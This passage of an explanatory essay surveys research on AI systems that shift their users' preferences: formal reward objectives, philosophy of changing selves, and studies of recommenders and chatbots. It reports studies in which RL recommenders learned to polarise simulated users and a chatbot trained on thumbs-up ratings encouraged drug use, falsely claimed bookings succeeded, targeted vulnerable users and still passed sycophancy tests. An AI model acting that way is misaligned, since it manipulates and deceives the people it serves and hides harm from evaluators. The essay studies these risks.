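| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to be a poet | Shows clickbait |
| Natural-shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to be a poet | Shows clickbait |
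| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Pushes him to be a poet | Shows clickbait |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

Derek's case shows that an assistant can change a person's original preferences even while following them. His original scores favour the poet's life, so the assistant gets him to live it, and living it turns him against it. The assistant then keeps him in that life, even though his current scores rate it at −10 a step.

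The constrained objective and ParetoUD avoid harm in all three cases by doing nothing or by showing the default news. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either err towards undesirable influence or are too risk-averse. Their evidence is stronger for undesirable influence than for excessive caution. They marked each policy as desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, while warning that readers might disagree. By their own marks, the constrained objective did acceptably in every example they tried. The objection to it is that an assistant that is never allowed to change anyone is of little use as a tutor or therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people. The example of Ana and her friend is a more concrete objection to ParetoUD.

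The examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail, not how often it would fail with real users. They also assume that the assistant knows Ana's possible scores and what changes them, which it often couldn't learn from records of behaviour. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, since the earlier and later person would still disagree even if the assistant had perfect knowledge. They add that people help each other acceptably without having settled the question, and hope assistants could do the same.

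### A defence of real-time reward

Somebody might accept the verdict on Bob because, if a conspiracy theorist really gets 100 from each step and the original Bob loses only 100 once, perhaps the AI does him a favour. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes scores can be added up over time and compared between a person's earlier and later selves, and philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. A commenter on Armstrong's heroin model had raised a similar problem about putting different utilities on a common scale.

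Adding up scores from different preference states gives a very odd result in one constructed case. A person scores being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Influence puts them in a state where they score being left alone 25 and being influenced 20. They prefer being left alone in both states, and by the same margin. Over five steps, leaving them alone earns 25 in real-time reward. Influencing them for four steps and then stopping earns 0 + 3 × 20 + 25 = 85, so an AI that maximizes real-time reward influences them against their preference in both states. Someone who thinks that a happier person is better off regardless of their preferences might still approve, but an assistant built on that view is no longer trying to do what people want.

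A person who knows how the assistant adds up her scores could also exaggerate them. Ana could keep the assistant from starting her on the cello by scoring the first session −20, because −20 + 4 × 3 = −8. If the designers then consulted the Ana who loves the cello, she could raise her own score from 3 to 6, which would bring the total to 4, and the assistant would start her on it again. Both would have reason to keep exaggerating.

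### Limits on how a person may change

Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend the DR-MDP. They object that ParetoUD would probably often recommend inaction in real situations, and that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not always bad. In their version, θ has several layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to values. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to limits on how it may change the person.

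One limit is on conflict between the layers. If D(t) measures how far the layers disagree at step t, a policy is acceptable only if

D(0) + γD(1) + γ²D(2) + … ≤ ε

where γ can give later conflict less weight and ε is the amount of conflict the designer will tolerate. This could separate the cello from gambling. Suppose that Ana's gambling clashes with her plan to save for a house and produces 0.6 of conflict each evening, while the cello produces 0.1. With γ at 1, five evenings add up to 3 for gambling and 0.5 for the cello, so a limit of 1 allows only the cello. The extra information does the work here, as one would expect from the objection about incomplete numbers.

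But the conflict also disappears if Ana stops caring about the house. An assistant could meet the limit by weakening her commitment to her longer-term plans, so it would need a separate restriction on manipulation. Kanwal and Tran include protection against manipulation among their aims.

Another of their limits is reflective endorsement, which accepts a policy only if the person, looking back from their final state, would not much prefer some readily available change to what happened. After five evenings, Ana endorses the gambling as readily as the cello, so this limit has the same weakness as final reward. It would rule out the gambling only if the final state came late enough for her to regret having gambled.

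Other recent work treats changing preferences mainly as something to track. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a memory of what its user likes and updates it through interaction, for example when the user's favourite drink changes. The formal model allows the user's preferences to change at any time and defines the best action by the user's current preferences. An agent that meets this standard would offer Ana the cello as soon as she loved it, as a myopic assistant does after her friend's visit. It would also offer her gambling as soon as she loved that, even if its own earlier suggestion had started her on it.

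Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function in their model scores what happens to a person but can't directly score the change from one reward function to another. Ana might score tonight's session −2 and still wish to become somebody who loves the cello. An assistant using initial reward would leave her on the sofa, and she could reasonably complain that it had ignored what she asked for.

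## Taking up an activity in order to come to like it

People sometimes take up an activity they dislike because they want to learn to enjoy it. Chapman and Gneezy call this an "as if" activity, because the person behaves as if they already had the preference and hopes that it will follow. For example, someone might start drinking coffee to fit in, or commit to exercise for its benefits. Chapman and Gneezy describe two phases. In the first, the person needs something, such as their own resolve or an outside reward, to get them to do what they dislike. In the second, they keep doing it because they now like it. Chapman and Gneezy quote the Talmud, which advises people to study for a reward because they will end up studying for its own sake.

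Their evidence for this is indirect. The mere-exposure effect and the other mechanisms they cite also work on people who aren't trying to change, so this evidence doesn't show that trying helps. They note that pushing someone who resists may change their behaviour only for a while, but leave the question to future research. To test whether trying helps, an experimenter could pay two groups of reluctant beginners to take the same lessons and ask only one group to try to like them.

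They also say the right incentive depends on how the person is expected to come to like the activity. If the person may already have a preference they haven't discovered, a sponsor could pay them to try ten kinds of exercise once each. If the person has to acquire the taste, the sponsor should pay for one activity repeatedly until the person enjoys it. A parent might reward a child for repeatedly eating the vegetable they dislike least.

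People who pretend to like something can also persuade themselves that they like it when they don't, as Chapman and Gneezy mention. They suggest that someone who really likes the taste of coffee would happily drink good decaf with nobody watching. A reward learner that sees someone order coffee every morning with colleagues should therefore check what they drink alone at home.

### Whose preference should decide?

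Suppose Ana, who dislikes the cello, is thinking about taking lessons so that she will come to love it. With the same scores as before, five evenings of playing are worth −10 to the present Ana and 15 to the later one, and never playing is worth 0 to both. She can't follow the usual advice to choose what you value most without first deciding which scores to use.

One answer is to use her present scores. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, defended this in a comment on *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (Armstrong, 2017). An agent designing a new agent will judge each design by its own current utility function, so it will normally give the new agent the same function. On this view, Ana is designing next month's Ana, and she has no reason to make her love something she now scores at −2. The argument explains why many people would refuse a pill that made them love gambling,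 however much they would enjoy gambling afterwards.

In his post, Armstrong argues that freezing a person's reward can almost destroy one of their sources of reward. He imagines a person with a long-term reward and a short-term reward that loses weight much faster with delay. The person restarts the calculation each day, so today's pleasures always count fully. Suppose finishing a degree loses 1 per cent of its weight per day of delay and a good dinner loses 10 per cent. If the person fixed today's weights for good, then in thirty days the degree would count for 0.74 of its full weight and a dinner for 0.04. Dinner would have about 6 per cent of its present importance relative to the degree, and that share would keep shrinking.

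The philosopher Richard Pettigrew poses a simpler problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). Erik can pay £50 this month for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but will probably hate it then. Someone who thinks Erik should decide by his present preferences can reply that he now wants his ninety-year-old self to enjoy himself. This reply works because Erik wants physical pleasure at both ages. Pettigrew points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) that it is harder to find such an unchanging aim behind a decision to become a parent.

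The argument for using Ana's later scores is that the later Ana will do nearly all the playing and will know what it is like. But people can be glad about choices that were plainly wrong when they made them. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would avoid this risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and prefer having them to having any other. So if she conceives now, she will later prefer not to have waited.

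A person's later preferences can also lead her to regret whichever option she chooses. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards so that the novel no longer met them, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

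Later approval is especially weak evidence when somebody else caused the change. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people nudged would judge it acceptable themselves. Pettigrew, developing a worry raised by Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul, imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a man adopt a child. The man comes to love the child, learns what the government did, and says he is happy it did so. The government's actions pass Thaler and Sunstein's test even though they violated his autonomy.

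Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group of successive selves and averages their utilities, giving each self a weight. If Ana's present self gets weight w and her later self gets the rest, five evenings of playing are worth

w × (−10) + (1 − w) × 15

which is above zero whenever w is less than 0.6. This avoids ignoring either Ana, and it lets her explain her decision as a compromise.

It is hard to choose the weights, or even to count the selves. If each evening's Ana is a separate self with an equal weight, one of the five scores the plan −10 and four score it 15, so the average is 10 and she should play. If we also count the Anas of the five evenings before the lessons, who disliked the cello too, six selves score the plan −10 and four score it 15, so the average is 0 and she has no reason to start. Pettigrew notes that a self might instead last for years, from one change of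 preference to the next, which would leave two selves and an average of 2.5. He also asks whether past selves need any weight at all. He discusses Blandine, who wanted to be a musician but has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. Few people would tell her to join a band because she used to want to.

A reward learner cannot determine from records of Ana's evenings which of these rules is right, but the rules require different data. A learner that uses her present scores needs a measurement from before the first session, because her later behaviour will no longer show what she wanted then. One that uses her later scores has to predict them from people who started out like her and continued. One that averages the two needs both sets of scores on a common scale, and the date her preference changed.

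### Wanting to have a preference

Ana may also have preferences about her own preferences. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time, but he wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He expects that spending time with his friend Gail, who has the balance he admires, would move his preferences towards hers. On the view that these higher-order preferences decide, he should see more of her, and Ana should take up the cello if she would rather be someone who loves it. This view explains why taking up the cello seems different from taking up gambling even when the scores are identical, since few people wish they loved gambling.

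Pettigrew objects that these higher-order preferences often change along with the ordinary ones. Someone without children may want to keep preferring a child-free life, but after adopting may be just as glad to have a parent's preferences. He also asks why a clash between the two levels should lead people to revise the lower preference and not the higher one. Giang could instead decide that he was wrong to envy Gail.

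A reward learner can at least ask Ana, before she starts playing, whether she would like to become someone who loves it. Her answer is informative because playing has not yet changed her. If the learner asks only afterwards, it cannot tell whether her wish led her to start or came from playing.

The philosopher Agnes Callard thinks that people can pursue a value before they properly understand it. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017), she calls this aspiration and distinguishes it from self-cultivation, in which a person changes to serve a value they already have. Her example of self-cultivation is giving up vegetarianism because her relatives in Hungary always cooked meat and she valued being a good guest. Her example of aspiration is her doctorate in classics. When she began it, she could say only vaguely what she hoped to gain from it. She read thousands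 of pages and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin, and she was "trying to come to like it". By this distinction, Chapman and Gneezy's coffee drinker is a self-cultivator, because fitting in was the aim from the start.

Ana spends months between disliking the cello and loving it, when she partly sees what is good about playing and works to see more. If Callard is right, it is therefore a mistake to describe her choice as a contest between her earlier and later selves. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard argues that more familiar kinds of reason cannot explain such a pursuit. She proposes a new kind, which combines something that appeals to the person now with the value they hope to grasp.

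Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, doubts that a new kind of reason is needed. He once hated running but liked being outside, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, and he deliberately tried to enjoy the running itself. As he ran more, it became easier and he noticed pleasures he had missed, such as control over his fatigue. He had ordinary reasons to run at every stage, and he gained more as he went on. He adds that people rarely understand their goals completely, even when arguing with a friend. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another review of Callard's book, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but don't desire them.

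Katsafanas seems right that ordinary reasons can explain most cases, but one of Callard's examples shows what a reward learner could look for. Two students, whom Katsafanas calls Brad and Jane, take a music class, and both want a good grade. Jane also wants to learn to appreciate music, but she doesn't yet, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. A learner that saw her do this would correctly infer that she doesn't much enjoy listening. It would miss her aim unless it also saw that, unlike Brad, she turns down ways to get the grade without coming to appreciate music.

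### Choosing without knowing what it will be like

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot make some choices by comparing expected values. Her example is the choice to become a vampire. How good a vampire's life would be for you depends on what it is like, and you cannot find that out while still human. If parenthood is similar, people cannot decide whether to become parents by comparing expected values, because they do not know the value of one of the options.

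One reply is that Ana can learn from people who have already made the choice. Suppose that, of 100 reluctant beginners like her, 70 come to score a session +3 and 30 keep scoring it −2. Her expected later score is then 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−2) = 1.5, which she can calculate without knowing what loving the cello feels like. The reply is stronger for cello lessons than for parenthood because she can stop the lessons. It assumes that the beginners' scores mean the same as hers. It also predicts only her later scores, so she still has to decide how much weight to give them.

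Paul suggests that a choice of this kind might be rational if the person has a higher-order preference for acquiring new preferences. Callard objects that this reason is too general, since it supports having a child and emigrating equally well. Paul's argument implies that a reward learner cannot tell from Ana's record before her first lesson how much she would like playing. Her refusals show what she expects of it, so the reward learner should use other beginners' records to estimate how much she would like it.

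### Liking what is available

So far Ana has been free to do something else. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster described people whose preferences adjust to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He called such preferences adaptive and distinguished them from those people form on purpose. If Ana came to love the cello in a house with no books, television or visitors, her love might reflect the lack of anything else to do.

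This matters most to anyone who relies on later preferences, because they could make a person content without giving the person anything. An assistant could remove Ana's other options, wait for her to like what was left and then report that she was satisfied. The objection is that adapting to circumstances is often sensible. If a runner injures her knee and comes to love swimming, it would be odd to discount her enjoyment because she can no longer run.

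A reward learner can look for adaptation by restoring the alternatives. If Ana goes back to reading as soon as there are books in the house, the cello was probably a substitute. If she keeps playing, the result is harder to interpret, because months of playing may have built up a habit stock that would make her continue even if she had started only because she had no books.

### Did the value change, or only the estimate of it?

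All of these positions assume that Ana's preference really changes. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who write about AI alignment, think such changes are unusual. They claim that people have beliefs about their own values, and that most apparent changes of value are changes in these beliefs. People revise them as they would any other belief, using as evidence the brain's reward signals, such as the pleasure or disgust of trying a food. On their view, if Ana comes to love the cello, she has probably learned something about her values that was already true in the first month.

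If so, much of the dispute about whose preference should decide disappears. The later Ana is the same person with better information, so her judgement should usually count for more, just as people trust someone's opinion of sushi more after that person has tried it.

Their main evidence is the way people talk. People say they thought they wanted something, tried it and found it disappointing, which sounds like correcting a mistake. Readers pointed out that people also say something used to be the centre of their life and no longer is, which sounds like a change in what they value. Wentworth expects the first kind to be typical but accepts that this is hard to check, because most people don't distinguish the two.

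One reader doubted that there is an answer to whether a person always liked something he enjoys on first trying it. If he tried ant larvae for the first time and enjoyed them, he would learn what they taste like, but asking whether he had always liked them would be like asking whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. He compared a person to wine, which changes as it matures rather than becoming what it always was.

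*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) offers a way to tell whether a person's values have changed or only their beliefs about those values. Harry Potter doesn't exist, but readers can still learn facts about him and get them wrong, because the books describe a consistent character. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a person's values are likewise whatever consistent pattern best accounts for the person's reward signals. If one set of values accounts for the signals throughout, only the person's beliefs changed. If an earlier set and a later set describe the signals more compactly, the values changed. They give ageing and pregnancy as examples of real change, since the body starts sending different signals.

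A commenter tested the criterion on rats that avoid salt until they are deprived of it and then seek it out. Their reward signals reverse, but he thought it more useful to say that the rats always value keeping their bodies in balance. The reply was that the criterion gives the same result, as long as that single value describes the signals more compactly than two values would. But then whether a value has changed depends on which inputs a value may have. If a habit stock can be an input, one fixed rule covers all of Ana's reward signals, so by the criterion her values never change, however much she comes to love playing.

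Drugs cause a different problem. Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as a faulty signal, like a television whose screen goes half blue, so the rush is not evidence of what the user values. A commenter replied that some users say the drug is wonderful and others say it has hijacked them. Both descriptions are coherent, and he thinks they differ in whether the users like the thought of themselves taking the drug. Another reader argued that no evidence could settle such disagreements. Wentworth answered that some quantities stay slightly uncertain even when all the data are in, and that two people may start from different assumptions. This is a fair defence of talking about values, but a reward learner still needs an assumption that no observation can correct, as it did in Armstrong's heroin model.

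The claim does suggest a test for simpler cases. A learner could play Ana the same cello recording in her first month and again a year later, and ask her to rate her enjoyment each time. The learner could not rely on her choices instead, because they depend on what she believes she will enjoy. If she enjoyed the recording just as much in the first month, she already liked the music, and the learner has good reason to trust her later judgement over her earlier one. If her enjoyment rose, the learner still has to decide whether to serve her earlier or later preferences.

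## Recommender systems whose users' tastes follow what they watch

Recommender systems choose much of what people watch, listen to and read. A recommender system is a program that picks a few items for each user from a large catalogue, as YouTube does when it chooses videos for its front page. Operators usually train these systems to increase clicks or viewing time. If watching something makes a person like it more, the system helps to form the tastes it is supposed to predict.

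When users' tastes follow what they watch, a recommender system can create a loop. The system uses a user's past clicks to predict what she will like and shows her a few videos. She picks one of them, and watching it shifts her taste a little, which influences her next click. The operators then train the system on that click as evidence of what she likes, and it shows her more of the same.

### Tastes that turn towards the feed, or away from it

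Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, put the loop into mathematics. They represent a person's taste as an arrow p of length one, in a space whose directions stand for features such as genre. Each video is another arrow of length one, q. The person's rating of the video is p·q, which is 1 if the two arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each video the taste becomes

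p + η × (p·q) × q

rescaled to length one, where η is how easily the taste moves. The arrow turns towards a video the person likes and away from one they dislike. With η at 0.2, repeating one kind of video changes its rating as follows.

| First rating | After 5 videos | After 10 videos | After 20 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| −0.1 | −0.24 | −0.53 | −0.97 |

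The people at 0.1 and −0.1 start with nearly the same taste, but after twenty videos one loves this kind of video and the other hates it. Earlier work on the same model found that if everybody watches the same items, even randomly chosen ones, the population almost always splits into two groups with opposite tastes.

To get high ratings, a system that chooses separately for each person only has to find something the person doesn't dislike and keep recommending it. If the first video is rated 0.5 and the system recommends that kind of video forever, the ratings fall short of a perfect 1 by about 2.5 points in total. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that getting high ratings is almost trivially easy in their model. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that a system has identified what a person liked.

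Suppose Ana rates cello videos and cooking videos 0.71 each, and the system shows her ten cello videos. Her rating for cello rises to 0.99 and her rating for cooking falls to 0.16, although she has watched no cooking videos. If the system had started with cooking, the reverse would have happened. Either way, its records would seem to confirm that its first recommendation suited her. Dean and Morgenstern call the result mode collapse, because people with varied tastes all converge on the nearest item in the catalogue. The fall in cooking is partly because the model represents her tastes as an arrow of fixed length, so one rating cannot rise unless the other falls. A real person might come to love cello videos and still enjoy cooking ones.

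They then set the system a different goal, to keep the person's taste close to where it began. A random mix of items can do this, whereas always showing the closest available item moves the taste to that item. If Ana's taste lies midway between chamber music and film scores and she rates both 0.87, a feed of only chamber music pulls her rating for film scores down towards 0.5, while an even random mix keeps her taste near the middle. The method works only if her taste becomes harder to shift over time and the catalogue has suitable items on both sides of it. The system must also know her starting taste, which is difficult because every video that could reveal it also changes it.

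Tastes may also shift away from what users watch. Dean and Morgenstern mention evidence that people soon tire of very similar items, in which case a feed of cello videos would lower a user's rating of them.

### Systems that learn to move tastes

That drift can happen without any plan. But some operators train recommenders by reinforcement learning, which searches by trial and error for the highest total reward over a long period, and such a system may learn that changing users' tastes increases its reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls this user tampering. By its definition, a system exploits user tampering if it makes some recommendation that it would not have learned to make if its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

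The test used five simulated users. Each saw 30 political posts, and each post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Seeing a post from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on posts from their own side later, up to a probability of 0.75.

The system learned to exploit this with every user except the centrist. With the two left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, and then it relied on the resulting polarisation. It did this because polarising them could earn more clicks overall. Thirty left-wing posts would earn 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks from the strong-left user. If eight right-wing posts (an invented figure) were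 enough to reach the maximum, the system would earn 8 × 0.1 clicks from those and 22 × 0.75 from the left-wing posts that followed, or about 17 in total.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, citing studies of social media, and describe it as greatly simplified. The simulation therefore shows that a standard learning method will find and use such an effect if it exists, but it is not evidence that real users respond this way.

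They also argue that some remedies for agents that tamper with their own reward functions fail for recommender systems, including counterfactual ones like the rule that helped the child with the banker and doctor parents. Those remedies assume that what the system observes as it acts doesn't depend on the person's hidden preferences. A recommender observes clicks, which do depend on those preferences, and it could learn nothing without the clicks.

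### Estimating a shift before it happens

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed that designers predict how a new recommender will change its users' preferences before releasing it. Ordinary engagement measures can't detect these changes, because a system that overwrote someone's preferences would still score well if the person kept clicking.

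Their method starts from the logs of an existing system, which record the items it offered and the item each user chose. They train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from the user's history. The softmax rule turns those preferences into a probability for each item on the next list, and training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. They test a new recommender by simulation. It offers a list, they sample a choice from the predicted probabilities, and they add both to the history before it offers the next list. They average many such runs to forecast how users' preferences will change.

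The logs record users' choices but not their preferences, so Carroll and colleagues have to assume a rule that links the two. They acknowledge that different estimates of preferences could predict the same choices. A bad assumption can still sometimes be noticed, because in their tests the network predicted choices less accurately when the assumed rule was worse.

The next step is to decide which shifts are a problem. Instead of defining harmful shifts, they define two "safe" ones and treat anything far from them as suspect. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur if the user saw a random feed, which they call the natural preference shift. They then train the recommender to maximise

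value by current preferences + value by initial preferences + value by random-feed preferences

with equal weights. An item the user loves now, but would have disliked without the recommender, earns little.

The test used simulated users with 10,000 sessions of ten choices each. The users adjusted their tastes towards whatever they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a system could gain by shifting users towards those tastes. The table gives the average value of the items users chose over a session.

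| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised system that plans ahead pleased its users most, but what they watched was worth nothing by their initial preferences. It had moved most users' tastes to the same region. Planning only one step ahead reduced this problem but did not remove it. The penalty reduced the planning system's value by current preferences by about 30 per cent. The unpenalised system's high total by that measure is less impressive than it looks, because the training maximised that total.

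Those figures come from systems trained directly on the simulated users. A real designer would have only the network's model of those users, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the comparison with systems trained on the model. The penalised system then scored a true total of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The model's estimates ranked the two correctly but put the unpenalised system at 7.17, more than twice its true score, so a designer relying on them would have badly underestimated its harm.

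Carroll and colleagues say they designed the simulation so that a planning system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real settings may differ. Neither they nor Kasirzadeh and Evans tested real people.

### What has happened to real users

Experiments on real platforms show that a feed changes what people do. Kanwal and Tran cite one on 689,003 Facebook users, in which altering the feed changed the emotions people expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither measured whether watching a kind of video makes a person like it more.

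Audits of YouTube disagree about what it recommends. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one study that found a filter bubble, a feed that narrows to what the user already agrees with, mostly for right-leaning users. Another study examined about 800 political channels and found that the algorithm favoured mainstream and neutral channels over extreme ones. Audits record only what YouTube recommends, so they can't show whether viewers' tastes changed.

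The most direct test of whether watching recommended videos changes people's tastes found little effect. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran naturalistic experiments on YouTube and found limited effects on political polarisation. This is evidence against the simulations, in which ten or thirty items are enough to change a person's tastes a lot. It is weaker evidence against slow change, because a short experiment would miss tastes that changed as slowly as the brand preferences of people who moved to another state. Polarisation is also a different outcome from taste, since someone could come to like political videos without changing any opinion.

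*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment with about a million users in each of eight groups, enough to detect small effects. For five weeks, Netflix showed some users more of one category, such as films or unscripted programmes, and less of the others. The purpose was to measure how recommendations cause viewing and which titles replace which. To learn about taste, the experimenters would have to end the promotion and see whether people kept choosing the promoted category.

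*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform's temporary content-moderation campaign, which was meant to promote social good. The campaign changed what people did, and engagement stayed higher after it ended. The researchers infer that the recommender had adapted to the new behaviour, because both the feed and how often people acted on what it showed them had changed. They also infer that persuasion or novelty alone would not explain the pattern.

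The temporary campaign had a lasting effect partly because the recommender had trained on its data. An observer who saw only the users' clicks could easily attribute the whole effect to a habit stock. To separate the recommender's contribution from the users', an experimenter could give everyone the same feed after the campaign, from a system that had not trained on the campaign's data. Any remaining difference between the groups would then come from the users.

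Simulated users can't settle the question either. In *SimUSER* (2025), language models played 50 film viewers whose feed contained only action and horror. The simulated viewers came to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages, but this may only reflect descriptions of the mere-exposure effect in the models' training text. Researchers therefore have good evidence that recommendations change behaviour and that systems learn from the change, but for recommender systems, the idea that watching changes taste remains mostly an assumption.

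### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Developers of chatbots can create the same loop by training on users' ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, reports that human feedback remains central to chatbot training, although developers now add data generated from written principles. It also notes that most of this feedback captures short-term preferences. The feedback traditionally came from paid raters, about whom the model had no information, whereas a thumbs-up comes from the user, who has often told the chatbot a good deal about themselves.

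In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The study used 128,000 opening prompts in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

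In three of the settings, the chatbot exploited what users already wanted or couldn't see. It encouraged people who said they wanted to take drugs or steal, agreed with extreme political views, and claimed that a failed booking had succeeded. In the remaining setting, which is closer to Ana's case, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and anyone who tries it has a good experience and rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. An assistant that maximises real-time reward starts Ana on the cello for the same reason, but this chatbot needed no model of how people change. Williams and colleagues call the setting unrealistic, since few people would be so pleased so quickly.

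In a further experiment, only 2 per cent of the therapy chatbot's users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. Among 1,000 users, encouraging only the 20 who would reward it could please everyone, while encouraging all of them would displease 980. The trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user.

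The remedies they tried worked poorly. Mixing safety data into the training set, even as 75 per cent of the examples, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies about successful bookings but left the chatbot talking users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

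Training the chatbot over conversations of up to ten steps did not make it noticeably more harmful than training it over one or two. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so the experiments neither confirm nor refute the prediction that planning further ahead increases the incentive to influence users.

None of these users was real, but Williams and colleagues point to work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements led models to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), an experiment on how sycophantic chatbots affect novices, describes a case in a released product. It quotes OpenAI's explanation that one of its chatbots had become too agreeable because a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy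 in check.

Feedback may not be the main source of sycophancy, though. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through the stages of training, testing whether a model gives in when a user disputes its answer, sides with the user's stated beliefs or avoids challenging them. As its title indicates, it disputes that preference data are to blame. This is compatible with the 2024 experiments, in which the model tended to agree with users' politics before any training on their ratings, and that training strengthened the tendency. Flattery is also weaker evidence of a loop than it may seem, because a chatbot can tell people what they want to hear without changing their preferences.

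### Which shifts to penalise

Any penalty on shifting preferences needs a baseline for comparison, as the inaction policy was for the assistant. Both baselines from 2022 have faults. Using the initial preferences as the baseline can cause the same lock-in that kept Ana from the cello after her friend had started her on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans give a similar example, in which a user becomes interested in politics independently but the feed keeps showing almost no political content.

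A random feed allows for some change in users' tastes, but it still influences them through what it shows. If three quarters of the catalogue is football, a random feed is mostly football. In the 2022 simulation, the tastes of users who saw a random feed also drifted, in the opposite direction from those of users who saw the trained recommenders. Carroll and colleagues would have preferred to know how tastes change in a person who can see and consider everything on offer, but nobody can collect such data.

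Both baselines also penalise welcome changes. Suppose recommendations have raised the value Ana places on cello videos from −0.2 to 0.9, whereas a random feed would have left it at −0.1. She values cooking videos at 0.4 in all three cases. The penalised objective adds the three values, giving cello videos 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.6 and cooking videos 1.2, so the system shows her cooking. If a friend had introduced her to the cello instead, and the random-feed estimate took account of this, the cello's total would be 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.6 and the system would show her cello videos. The system's choice therefore depends on how she came to love the cello, even if she is equally glad of it in both cases. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback, since they intend the safe shifts as a cautious and incomplete list.

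Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* allows a limited amount of influence instead of discouraging all of it. If Δ(t) is the distance at step t between the person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline, a policy must satisfy

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

B is a budget for the total influence over time, and δ is described as a limit on its speed. But δ caps Δ(t), which measures how far the person is from the baseline, not how far they moved since the previous step. Suppose B is 3, δ is 0.3 and the baseline stays fixed for ten weeks. A feed that moves Ana's taste by 0.3 in the first week and then holds it there uses the whole budget and passes. One that moves it by 0.05 a week uses only 2.75 but fails in the seventh week, when the gap reaches 0.35. The rule therefore permits the sudden change and forbids the gradual one. To limit speed,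 it would have to cap how much the gap grows from one week to the next.

Because the rule uses expected preferences, a designer also has to apply it to each person separately rather than to a whole population. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the two people who began at 0.1 and −0.1 ended at 0.97 and −0.97. Their average stayed at zero, so applying the rule to their average would show no influence.

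Kanwal and Tran let others choose the distance measure, the two limits and the baseline. Being able to choose the baseline is useful because a tutoring system, they suggest, can be compared with a human tutor, who is supposed to change the student. They add that a system must not increase the factual errors on which people's preferences rest, and that it should keep a person's options open when it is unsure what they want. The first rule would count against a chatbot that hides the drawbacks of smoking, even if it shifts people's preferences only slightly.

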